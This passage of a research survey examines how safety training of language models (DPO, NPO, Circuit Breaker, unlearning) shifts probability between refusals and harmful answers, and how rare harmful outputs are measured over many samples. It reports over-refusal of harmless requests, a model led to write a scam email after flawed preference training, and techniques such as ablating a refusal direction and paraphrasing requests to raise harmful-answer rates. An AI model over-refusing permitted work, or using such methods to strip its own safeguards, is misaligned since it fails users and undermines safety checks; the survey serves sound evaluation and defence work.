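Circuit Breaker changes the model's internal representation of harmful answers instead of penalising their probability directly. On Llama, it limited the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks to 3.9% with little over-refusal, but on Mistral it caused more refusals of harmless questions than Safe Unlearning did. With DPO, pushing harder against harmful answers increased over-refusal on both models.

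Refusals of harmless prompts increased less in the DOOR experiments. Adding NPO to refusal training raised the refusal rate on XSTest only slightly, from 39.6% to 40.7% on Llama-3 and from 40.0% to 40.7% on Gemma. These levels are not comparable with those in the table, because the original models already refused about 41% and 42%. The version that emphasises refusal tokens reached 44.0% on both models. Zhao and her co-authors suspect that some of the openings in their training data were harmless, which would teach the model to break off harmless answers.

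Developers can reduce over-refusal by adding harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. Longer training may also help. Over ten passes through the DOOR data, Gemma's over-refusal tended to fall while its resistance to attacks held steady or improved, which suggests that the model was learning to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

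## Preference pairs: when probability moves to harmful answers

DPO greatly reduced harmful answers when Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained on pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. In another experiment, the same loss made models comply with harmful requests far more often, although the training was meant only to make them refuse. Most pairs in that experiment contained two refusals, so the loss usually penalized a refusal.

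### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO trains on prompts that each have a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. As with NPO, r is an answer's probability relative to the reference model. The loss is

−log σ(β · (log r⁺ − log r⁻)),

where σ is again the logistic function and β is often 0.1. The loss falls as the gap log r⁺ − log r⁻ widens. Its gradient is

−β · σ(−β · gap) · (∇log P(y⁺) − ∇log P(y⁻)).

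Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down with the same weight. This weight is proportional to σ(−β · gap), which starts at one half and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens.

The gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. An invented example shows that the loss can even favour this outcome.

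| β = 0.1 | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Preferred doubles, rejected halves | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.626 |
| Both fall | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 0.489 |

The last row has the lowest loss, even though the preferred answer's probability has fallen by nine tenths. Almost all the probability is now on the other answers, and the loss is the same whether they are refusals or instructions for a crime.

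The preferred answer can fall despite the upward push because both pushes act on the same weights. A small step changes its log probability in proportion to

‖∇log P(y⁺)‖² − ∇log P(y⁺) · ∇log P(y⁻).

The first term raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second is the side effect of penalizing the other answer, and it is large when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways. If the second term exceeds the first, the preferred answer becomes less likely.

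The drop in the probability of preferred answers can follow from the DPO loss itself, as well as from accidents of training. The original derivation of the loss starts from a goal that combines high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model on any answer. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the same loss also follows from a goal that penalises movement only on the answers in the training pairs. Every optimal solution to this second goal gives the training answers, including the preferred ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the training data has at least as high a reward, which is very likely when the data contain only two answers per prompt.

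### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the problem likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. During training, the average log probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or multi-token answers. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these is necessary by training models with up to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. Each run applied 100 DPO steps after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows averages over runs with different prompts.

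| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable gains, other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
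| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In every row, other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital, also gained probability. These were the only notable gains when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when the tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

The shift was temporary, however. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it, and by step 100, variants of "no" were the only top gainers. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, each opposite token was a top gainer in only one or two runs, also early in training. A test at the end of training would have missed the effect.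 Ordinary preference training covers many prompts and gives each pair only a few updates, so this early phase may matter more there.

The effect also depended on the model and its earlier training. Without the initial fine-tuning, no tokens with the opposite meaning stood out in OLMo-1B or Llama-3-8B, but in seven of ten Gemma-2B runs, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability after five steps.

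### Why similar answers cause displacement

Razin and colleagues attribute the shift to how a model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Every token z has a vector W_z, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z · h. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar unembeddings.

A DPO step moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, where W₊ and W₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. This changes the logit of any token z in proportion to

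W_z · (W₊ − W₋).

Suppose each unembedding is a single number that measures how positive a word is, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two words share. A move of one unit lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so the gap between them widens as intended. But it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, so "Yes" gains the most.

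Real unembeddings have many dimensions, and training changes them as well as h, which directly helps the preferred token. The theorem for single tokens combines these effects. Other things equal, the preferred token's log probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

W₊ · W₋ + Σ P(z) · W_z · (W₊ − W₋), summed over every other token z.

The first term measures how similar the preferred and rejected tokens are. The second is large when tokens that are already likely lie in the direction of the update. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it, so little of the update pointed toward "No".

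This account differs from the squeezing effect, in which a penalty tends to make the most likely token even more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO on a single pair of tokens can make the preferred token less likely only if h changes, and Ren and Sutherland's analysis holds h fixed. Squeezing may still influence which answers gain probability.

For longer answers, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

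CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

Like the gradient expression above, the formula takes the overlap between the two answers and subtracts the preferred answer's overlap with itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The score simplifies the full theorem, which multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because, on average, more than 69% of them were positive.

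To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Groups with higher scores always produced more displacement, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement. The score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they used a version that adjusts for length in the safety test.

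The theory is better at predicting how much probability the preferred answer loses than which answers gain it. Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe in general which long answers will gain. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked several types of answer in a test on 64 prompts. A single step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and others with a similar meaning, and barely affected unrelated answers. With many pairs, updates for one prompt also changed related answers to other prompts. This interference may be another cause of displacement.

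### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Safety training makes it easier to see where probability goes, because a judge can sort answers into refusals and non-refusals. Razin and colleagues used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and two models that already refused most of them. They built the training pairs as follows:

1. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1, so the examples were on-policy at the start.
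2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.
3. If the labels differed, the refusal became the preferred answer.
4. If the labels matched, a separate reward model chose the preferred answer.

They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness on other requests, so the training had no competing objective.

| Refusals on training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
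|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. These rates come from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If every non-refusal counts as harmful, the average probability of a harmful answer at this temperature rose from about 26% to 67% for Llama and from about 20% to 45% for Gemma.

The choice of preference pairs caused the shift towards harmful answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO usually favoured one refusal and penalised another. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's preferred answer began with "I cannot write an email", its rejected answer began with "I can't help you", and both ended with the same offer of other help. After training, Llama wrote a recruitment email.

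The shared wording may make such pairs especially risky. When two answers open with the same tokens, the gradients for those tokens cancel. The loss then does nothing to keep the opening "I" likely, and the updates from later tokens may make refusals in general less likely.

This experiment shows that penalising refusals can move probability to harmful answers, but not that penalising clearly harmful answers has the same effect. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two non-refusals, and refusals again fell. Those pairs reward one non-refusal and penalise the other, so they don't test what happens when a developer rewards a refusal over a harmful answer.

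### Choosing clearer pairs

One of the three remedies Razin and colleagues tried was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, about 18 pairs. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs whose two responses were of the same type, so the filter favoured examples in which the penalty fell on a non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusals fell again.

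Another remedy leaves the pairs alone and adds an ordinary likelihood term for the preferred answer:

DPO loss − λ · log P(y⁺).

Pal and colleagues proposed this kind of correction in 2024 with DPO-Positive (DPOP), and several other losses use a similar term. The extra term adds λ · ‖∇log P(y⁺)‖² to the rate at which the preferred answer's log probability changes. This is never negative, so a large enough λ can offset the side effects of the penalty. For each model, Razin and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most refusals on the training prompts.

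They also replaced the pairs with new ones made from human-labelled answers in SORRY-Bench, which came from a range of other models. Each new pair had a clear refusal as the preferred answer and a clear non-refusal as the rejected one.

| Training | Log probability of preferred answers, Gemma | Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| With a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
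| Lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose by more than with the likelihood term |
| Refusal against non-refusal | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Neither displacement nor the loss of refusals occurred with clear pairs. These pairs are the most relevant to training against harmful answers, and this result agrees with DPO's good results against jailbreaks. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate for these pairs was a fifth of the rate for the original ones. The filtered run avoids this problem because it kept the original rate, and it still increased refusals.

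The filtered run also shows why displacement alone is a poor measure of safety. Llama's preferred refusals typically became about a trillion times less likely (a fall of 27.7 log units), yet the model refused more often. Much of their probability must have moved to refusals worded differently.

Filtering discards most of the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, argue that pairs of similar answers may still contain useful information. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. This guards against changes that make both answers less likely, but the check covers only the two answers in the pair, so a change could pass while making a harmful third answer more likely.

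### Weakening the penalty

Other researchers have changed the loss so that it works on ordinary preference data without filtering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's term by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β · (log r⁺ − f · log r⁻)).

A small step now changes the preferred answer's log probability in proportion to

‖∇log P(y⁺)‖² − f · ∇log P(y⁺) · ∇log P(y⁻),

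so a smaller f reduces the side effect of the penalty. This helps only if the two gradients point in similar directions, which Yang and colleagues found for 71.4% of test pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The cost is a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback. With f at 0.95, perplexity on the preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under standard DPO, so there was much less displacement. The effect on answer quality was modest. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Llama scored 6.51 with standard DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.12 with f at 0.5. Raising f to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

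These tests measured general helpfulness, not safety, and tracked only the preferred and rejected answers, so they don't show whether harmful answers gained probability. DPO-Shift also left rejected answers more likely than standard DPO did, which is a drawback when the rejected answer is harmful. Gradient-gated DPO has the same drawback. By the same formula, DPO-Shift may help little on clear safety pairs, where the gradients of a refusal and a harmful answer may overlap much less.

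Pipano and colleagues propose a different correction, SquaredPO, in which each answer has its own β that grows as the answer becomes rarer:

−log σ(β · log r⁺ / r⁺ − β · log r⁻ / r⁻).

A fall in the preferred answer's probability now raises the loss steeply. But a much smaller fall in the rejected answer's probability is also enough to satisfy the loss. With β at 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability unchanged, the penalty has practically vanished once the rejected answer is 100 times less likely, whereas DPO's penalty is still at 77% of its initial strength. Pipano and colleagues tested the loss on summaries of Reddit posts and report less displacement than with DPO and competitive quality, but the test did not measure what happens to harmful answers.

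Gains from such changes may not carry over to other tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none outperformed the original after a correction for the number of tests.

### Suan and a safety test of DPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, designed a loss for safety training and compared it with DPO on harmful requests. Suan adds two terms. The preference term is

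−log σ(log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) + τ),

with τ set to 1. Unlike DPO, it compares the answers' current probabilities without reference to where they started. The push is 0.97 when the rejected answer is 100 times as likely as the preferred one, 0.27 when they are equally likely, and 0.004 when the preferred answer is 100 times as likely. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

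The other term pulls both answers back towards their probabilities under the reference model:

β · [log cosh(½ log r⁺) + log cosh(½ log r⁻)],

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The pull on each answer never exceeds β/2, or 0.05 at the chosen setting of 0.1, so it cannot dominate training. It limits how far a preferred answer can fall, but it also protects the rejected one. If a harmful answer has become much rarer than it was at the start, the pull outweighs the penalty once the refusal is about seven times as likely as the harmful answer. This makes the loss poorly suited to eliminating rare harmful answers.

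Cherednichenko and Klypa started from the base versions of eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and taught them to follow instructions. They then trained the models on pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, with one answer in each pair labeled safe and the other unsafe. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models.

| | Instruction training only | DPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|
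| Harmful answers: Malicious Instruct | 45.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |
| Harmful answers: HarmBench | 39.6% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Harmful answers: AdvBench | 42.6% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Harmful answers: SORRY-Bench | 39.3% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests: XSTest | 4.2% | 25.3% | 7.4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests: OR-Bench | 1.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% |

Suan gave more harmful answers than DPO in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and harmful-request test, but it refused fewer harmless requests in all 16 comparisons. Both results are consistent with Suan's weaker penalty. The harmful-request tests used plain requests, and Cherednichenko and Klypa leave jailbreaks to future work.

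They tracked the probability of preferred answers while training Gemma-2. It fell markedly under DPO, while Suan largely prevented the fall. They did not track which other answers became more probable, but the safety scores give indirect evidence. DPO cut Gemma-2's rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 38.3% to 5.6%, so the lost probability cannot have gone mainly to harmful answers. Some of it probably went to refusals, since the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.0% to 13.6%.

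DPO thus had opposite effects on SORRY-Bench in the two experiments. Non-refusals rose from about 26% to 67% when Razin and colleagues trained Llama mostly on pairs of refusals. Harmful answers fell from 39.3% to 4.1% on average when Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe answers with unsafe ones. The models and judges also differed, but Razin and colleagues' runs with clearer pairs suggest that the pairs were the main cause.

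The low rates under DPO are still weak evidence about low-probability answers, because Cherednichenko and Klypa sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.9, which can exclude rare harmful answers entirely.

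## Counting harmful answers over many samples

The share of prompts that yield a harmful answer under repeated sampling depends on both the average rate of harmful answers and how evenly the risk is spread across prompts. With an average rate of 1%, anywhere from 1% to 63% of prompts can yield at least one harmful answer within 100 samples each.

If the probability of a harmful answer averages m across prompts, the share of prompts that yield at least one within k samples lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. The share is highest when all prompts are equally risky, because extra probability on a prompt that would yield a harmful answer anyway does not raise it. Training can therefore lower the average and still increase the share, if it spreads the remaining probability more evenly across prompts.

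| Harmful mass | Average | Prompts that fail within 100 samples | Within 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% on every prompt | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A penalty that took a model from the first row to the last would cut the average to a tenth, but raise the share of prompts that fail within 1,000 samples from 1% to 63%. The average still matters because it gives the expected number of harmful answers across all traffic. But if someone wants one particular answer and can ask again after each refusal, their chance of getting it depends on the harmful mass of that one request.

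### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful output repeated sampling reveals in five models with safety training. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, without any jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and sampled 10,000 more at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

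| Requests with at least one harmful answer | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 times |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 times |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 times |

The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but beyond 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did. The ranking of two training methods could reverse in the same way, so a test with one answer per prompt may pick the wrong method.

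With this many samples, even rare errors by the judge can affect many requests. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer even from a model that always refused. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests, so its false alarm rate on that model's refusals can't be much above 1 in 50,000, unless the errors cluster on a few requests. The rate may be higher for models that word their refusals differently. Some of the flagged answers may also be of little practical use. One that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then offered general steps "for educational purposes".

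### A cheaper estimate

Ten thousand answers to 313 requests come to 3.13 million answers per model, and even that reveals little about harmful masses far below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample answers from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ).

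P is the probability of an answer under the model being tested, Q is its probability under the unsafe version, and h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the unsafe version produces a thousand times as often as the tested model counts as one thousandth.

Suppose the true harmful mass is 1 in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives each harmful answer 5,000 times as often, so half of its answers are harmful. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, there is a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

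Making the unsafe version requires no training. The researchers record the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average it for each set, and take the difference to get a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less.

The correction works well only if the unsafe version writes the same harmful answers the original model would. If it tends to write different ones, most of the correction's weights are close to zero and a rare large one dominates the estimate. Two adjustments keep the unsafe version close to the original. One mixes the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe version's, and the other switches to the original model after the first few tokens. The researchers use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each adjustment.

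With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison becomes less reliable as harmful answers become rarer. It excludes requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, and ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

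The method needs access to the model's weights, so developers could run it on their own models before and after adding a penalty to see whether the tail shrinks. Angell and colleagues did not do this, because they tested finished models.

### Rewording the request

The estimator was used to test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get around refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. Phi-4's rose from about 1 in a million to 19% when a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

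Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy, so the researchers also drew new samples for 100 of the requests.

| Requests with a harmful answer in 100 samples | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A penalty that makes harmful answers rare for one wording of a request may leave them common for another, and sampling many answers to the training prompts alone would not reveal this.

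Harmful masses measured on some prompts can also help to predict the risk on new ones. If a share F(τ) of test prompts has a harmful mass of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of prompts have a harmful mass above 10%, the chance that 500 prompts include at least one of them is 99.3%. Forecasts based on 30% of the paraphrased requests closely matched the results on the other 70%. But the split was random, so both parts contained paraphrases of the same requests. Forecasts for new topics would probably be less accurate.

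Jones and colleagues had made forecasts of this kind using the probability of a few prewritten harmful answers, because estimating the total probability of harmful answers by sampling took too much compute. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also studies rare behaviour over many prompts, but it measures overlong and repetitive answers from greedy decoding instead of harmful ones.

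### Guarantees from a limited sample

An estimate can be too low by chance. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate upper bounds that hold with a chosen level of confidence, 1 − α. They do this from samples alone, without assuming anything about the shape of the model's distribution.

One bound is for yes-or-no judgements. If S of n answers are harmful, the bound on the harmful mass is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. When no answer is harmful, this simplifies to

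1 − α^(1/n).

Scholten and colleagues use 1,024 samples per prompt and 99% confidence. The upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is then 0.45% for a prompt with no harmful answers in its samples and about 2% for a prompt with ten. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 samples with no harmful answers.

Another bound is for graded scores, such as how much of a secret an answer reveals. The probability that the next answer scores above x is at most

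(share of samples above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

This bound holds for every x at once, which makes it much looser. With 1,024 samples, the added term is 4.7 percentage points even if no sample scores above x. Shrinking that term to 1 in 10,000 would take about 230 million samples, so the yes-or-no bound is far better for rare harm.

Each guarantee covers one prompt and assumes the judge makes no mistakes. It also depends on the decoding settings. The researchers sampled with a top-p threshold of 0.9, so their bounds do not cover answers that begin with a token this threshold excludes.

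One study tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In the cases plotted in detail, the average toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers was well above that of the greedy answer for all three models. The bounds for the full set also indicated that greedy decoding understates the risk.

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling was larger in unlearning. A Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books revealed nothing under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. At 1,024 samples per question, a bound of 10% corresponds to about 8% of the answers leaking, so the high bounds reflect actual leaks and not just uncertainty.

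### The leak@k metric

A bound on the next answer doesn't directly show what happens over many attempts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this for models that have gone through unlearning. A scoring program gives each answer a score S between 0 and 1 for how much forgotten information it reveals, and the metric is the expected highest score among k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)].

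If the score is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. For a question with leak probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The researchers average leak@k over questions, so the result accounts for differences in risk between questions.

The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and keep the highest score, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next. Another is to measure the share of leaking answers and put it into the formula, which on average gives too low a value. The researchers instead draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and calculate the average result over every possible set of k of them. If c of the n answers leak, this is

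1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k contains no leak. The estimate is unbiased because k answers picked at random from n independent ones are themselves k independent answers.

If one of 200 answers leaks, a random set of 128 includes it with probability 128/200, so the estimate of leak@128 is 0.64. Putting the observed leak rate of p = 0.5% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^128 would give only 0.47. For graded scores, the researchers calculate the same quantity at every score threshold and average the results. When they repeated a whole evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation was below 0.01 for every k up to 128.

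### How penalised models fared on TOFU

The most detailed results come from TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors that Zhang, Lin and colleagues used to test NPO. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned facts about 200 authors and made it forget 20 of the authors. They sampled 200 answers to each of 400 questions about those 20, at a temperature of 1 and with no top-p cut-off. A language-understanding model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

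| Chance of a leak in k answers | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the other authors | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| Trained from scratch without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

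The last row is the baseline, a model that never saw the facts. In 128 attempts, it still gave a correct answer to 62% of the questions. It could do so by guessing, because many questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have few plausible answers. Most of NPO's 0.745 at 128 answers is therefore not evidence of remaining knowledge.

The excess over this baseline is a better measure. With one answer, the original model exceeds the baseline by 0.119 and the NPO model by 0.037, so NPO removed about 69% of the excess. With 128 answers, the figures are 0.264 and 0.123, a reduction of about 53%. Gradient ascent removed 23% of the excess with one answer and 19% with 128. Both penalties therefore removed a smaller share of the excess for someone who asks repeatedly than for someone who asks once.

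BLUR-NPO, which treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems instead of adding their losses, gave the right answer less often throughout than the baseline, a model that had never seen the answer. This suggests that the penalty suppressed the specific answer as well as removing the advantage of having learned it. That would be acceptable for harmful text, where the aim is to avoid the answer rather than to match a model that never learned it.

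Comparing methods at a single value of k, the number of answers sampled, can mislead. With one answer, LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 answers it leaked more. The ranking of most other methods stayed the same.

The leaks were also unevenly spread across questions. With NPO, 48% of questions leaked within eight answers and 75% within 128. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 0.206, 84% would have leaked within eight answers and practically all within 128. The share of questions without a leak fell roughly as a power of the number of answers. Each doubling of that number reduced the share by about 14% for NPO, compared with 10% for the model that never saw the facts.

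The NPO model leaked on 19% of questions under greedy decoding, and its average leak rate under sampling was nearly the same, at 20.5%. The average concealed two changes that almost cancelled out. Questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding now leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that had leaked under greedy decoding now did so in only 62.4%.

The entropy term in the table comes from Scholten and colleagues, who tried to prevent leaks under sampling by making the model's answers less varied. In their tests, which used a different model and a score based on word overlap, it greatly reduced the variation in leakage. Here it did worse than plain NPO at every k, perhaps partly because the researchers trained it with a low learning rate. As with the squeezing effect, concentrating probability on the most likely answer helps only if that answer is safe.

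Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts from real BBC news articles, which they scored by word overlap. NPO reduced the expected highest score from 0.38 to 0.23 for one answer, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 for 128 answers. Their own method, RULE, penalises leaks the model produces during training, and it leaked less on TOFU than any method in the table.

### The effect of top-p

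Top-p influenced these results more than temperature did. Leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of answers when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so the samples are nearly identical to the greedy answer.

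In one case, the researchers asked the NPO model for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv and kept the most revealing of 128 answers. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, that answer gave a wrong name. When only top-p was raised to 1, it gave the right one.

A test with a low top-p threshold wouldn't show whether a penalty shrinks the tail or leaves it in place, because top-p cuts off the tail during sampling without changing the model.

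Leaks often depend on one unlikely token. Another question, about the price of a driving test, had the answer £45.50. In the sampled answers that gave this price, the model assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the "4" after the pound sign, but 0.86 to the final "0". Once it had started the forgotten answer, it assigned high probability to the rest. The same pattern in a harmful answer is a problem for unlikelihood training, because the loss has a very small gradient on an opening token that is already unlikely.

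### Hazardous knowledge and over-forgetting

Reisizadeh and colleagues also used the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They compared NPO, which lowers the probability of particular answers, with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. They applied both methods to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

The NPO model leaked nothing at any k. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A judge model found no useful information in its written answers, but those answers were gibberish. When asked which country has the most peanuts contaminated with a certain fungus, the NPO model produced placeholder symbols followed by a request for a review of a kitchen appliance. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose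 it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

RMU leaked almost nothing when temperature and top-p were both 0.2. With both at 1, leakage rose steadily with the number of answers.

On this test, NPO reduced the probability of hazardous answers across many samples, and most of the lost probability went to nonsense. The experiment did not include the training on refusals that made the replies sensible in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

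The TOFU results apply only partly to harmful requests. TOFU tests invented facts, and a model can guess an author's genre far more easily than a working recipe for a weapon, so lucky guesses should matter less for dangerous instructions. Most chat models also have an established refusal that could absorb the probability removed from penalized answers, while TOFU models don't. But a harmful request can have many useful answers, whereas a fact has one correct answer, so probability removed from one harmful answer can move to other useful ones. We therefore can't use the TOFU numbers to predict how a safety penalty would perform, but we can directly use the method of measuring at several values of k.

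### Toxic text before and after training

No published study appears to have counted dangerous instructions over thousands of samples before and after training with a penalty. The closest evidence concerns toxic language and uses 25 samples per prompt, the number *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used to measure the chance that at least one is toxic.

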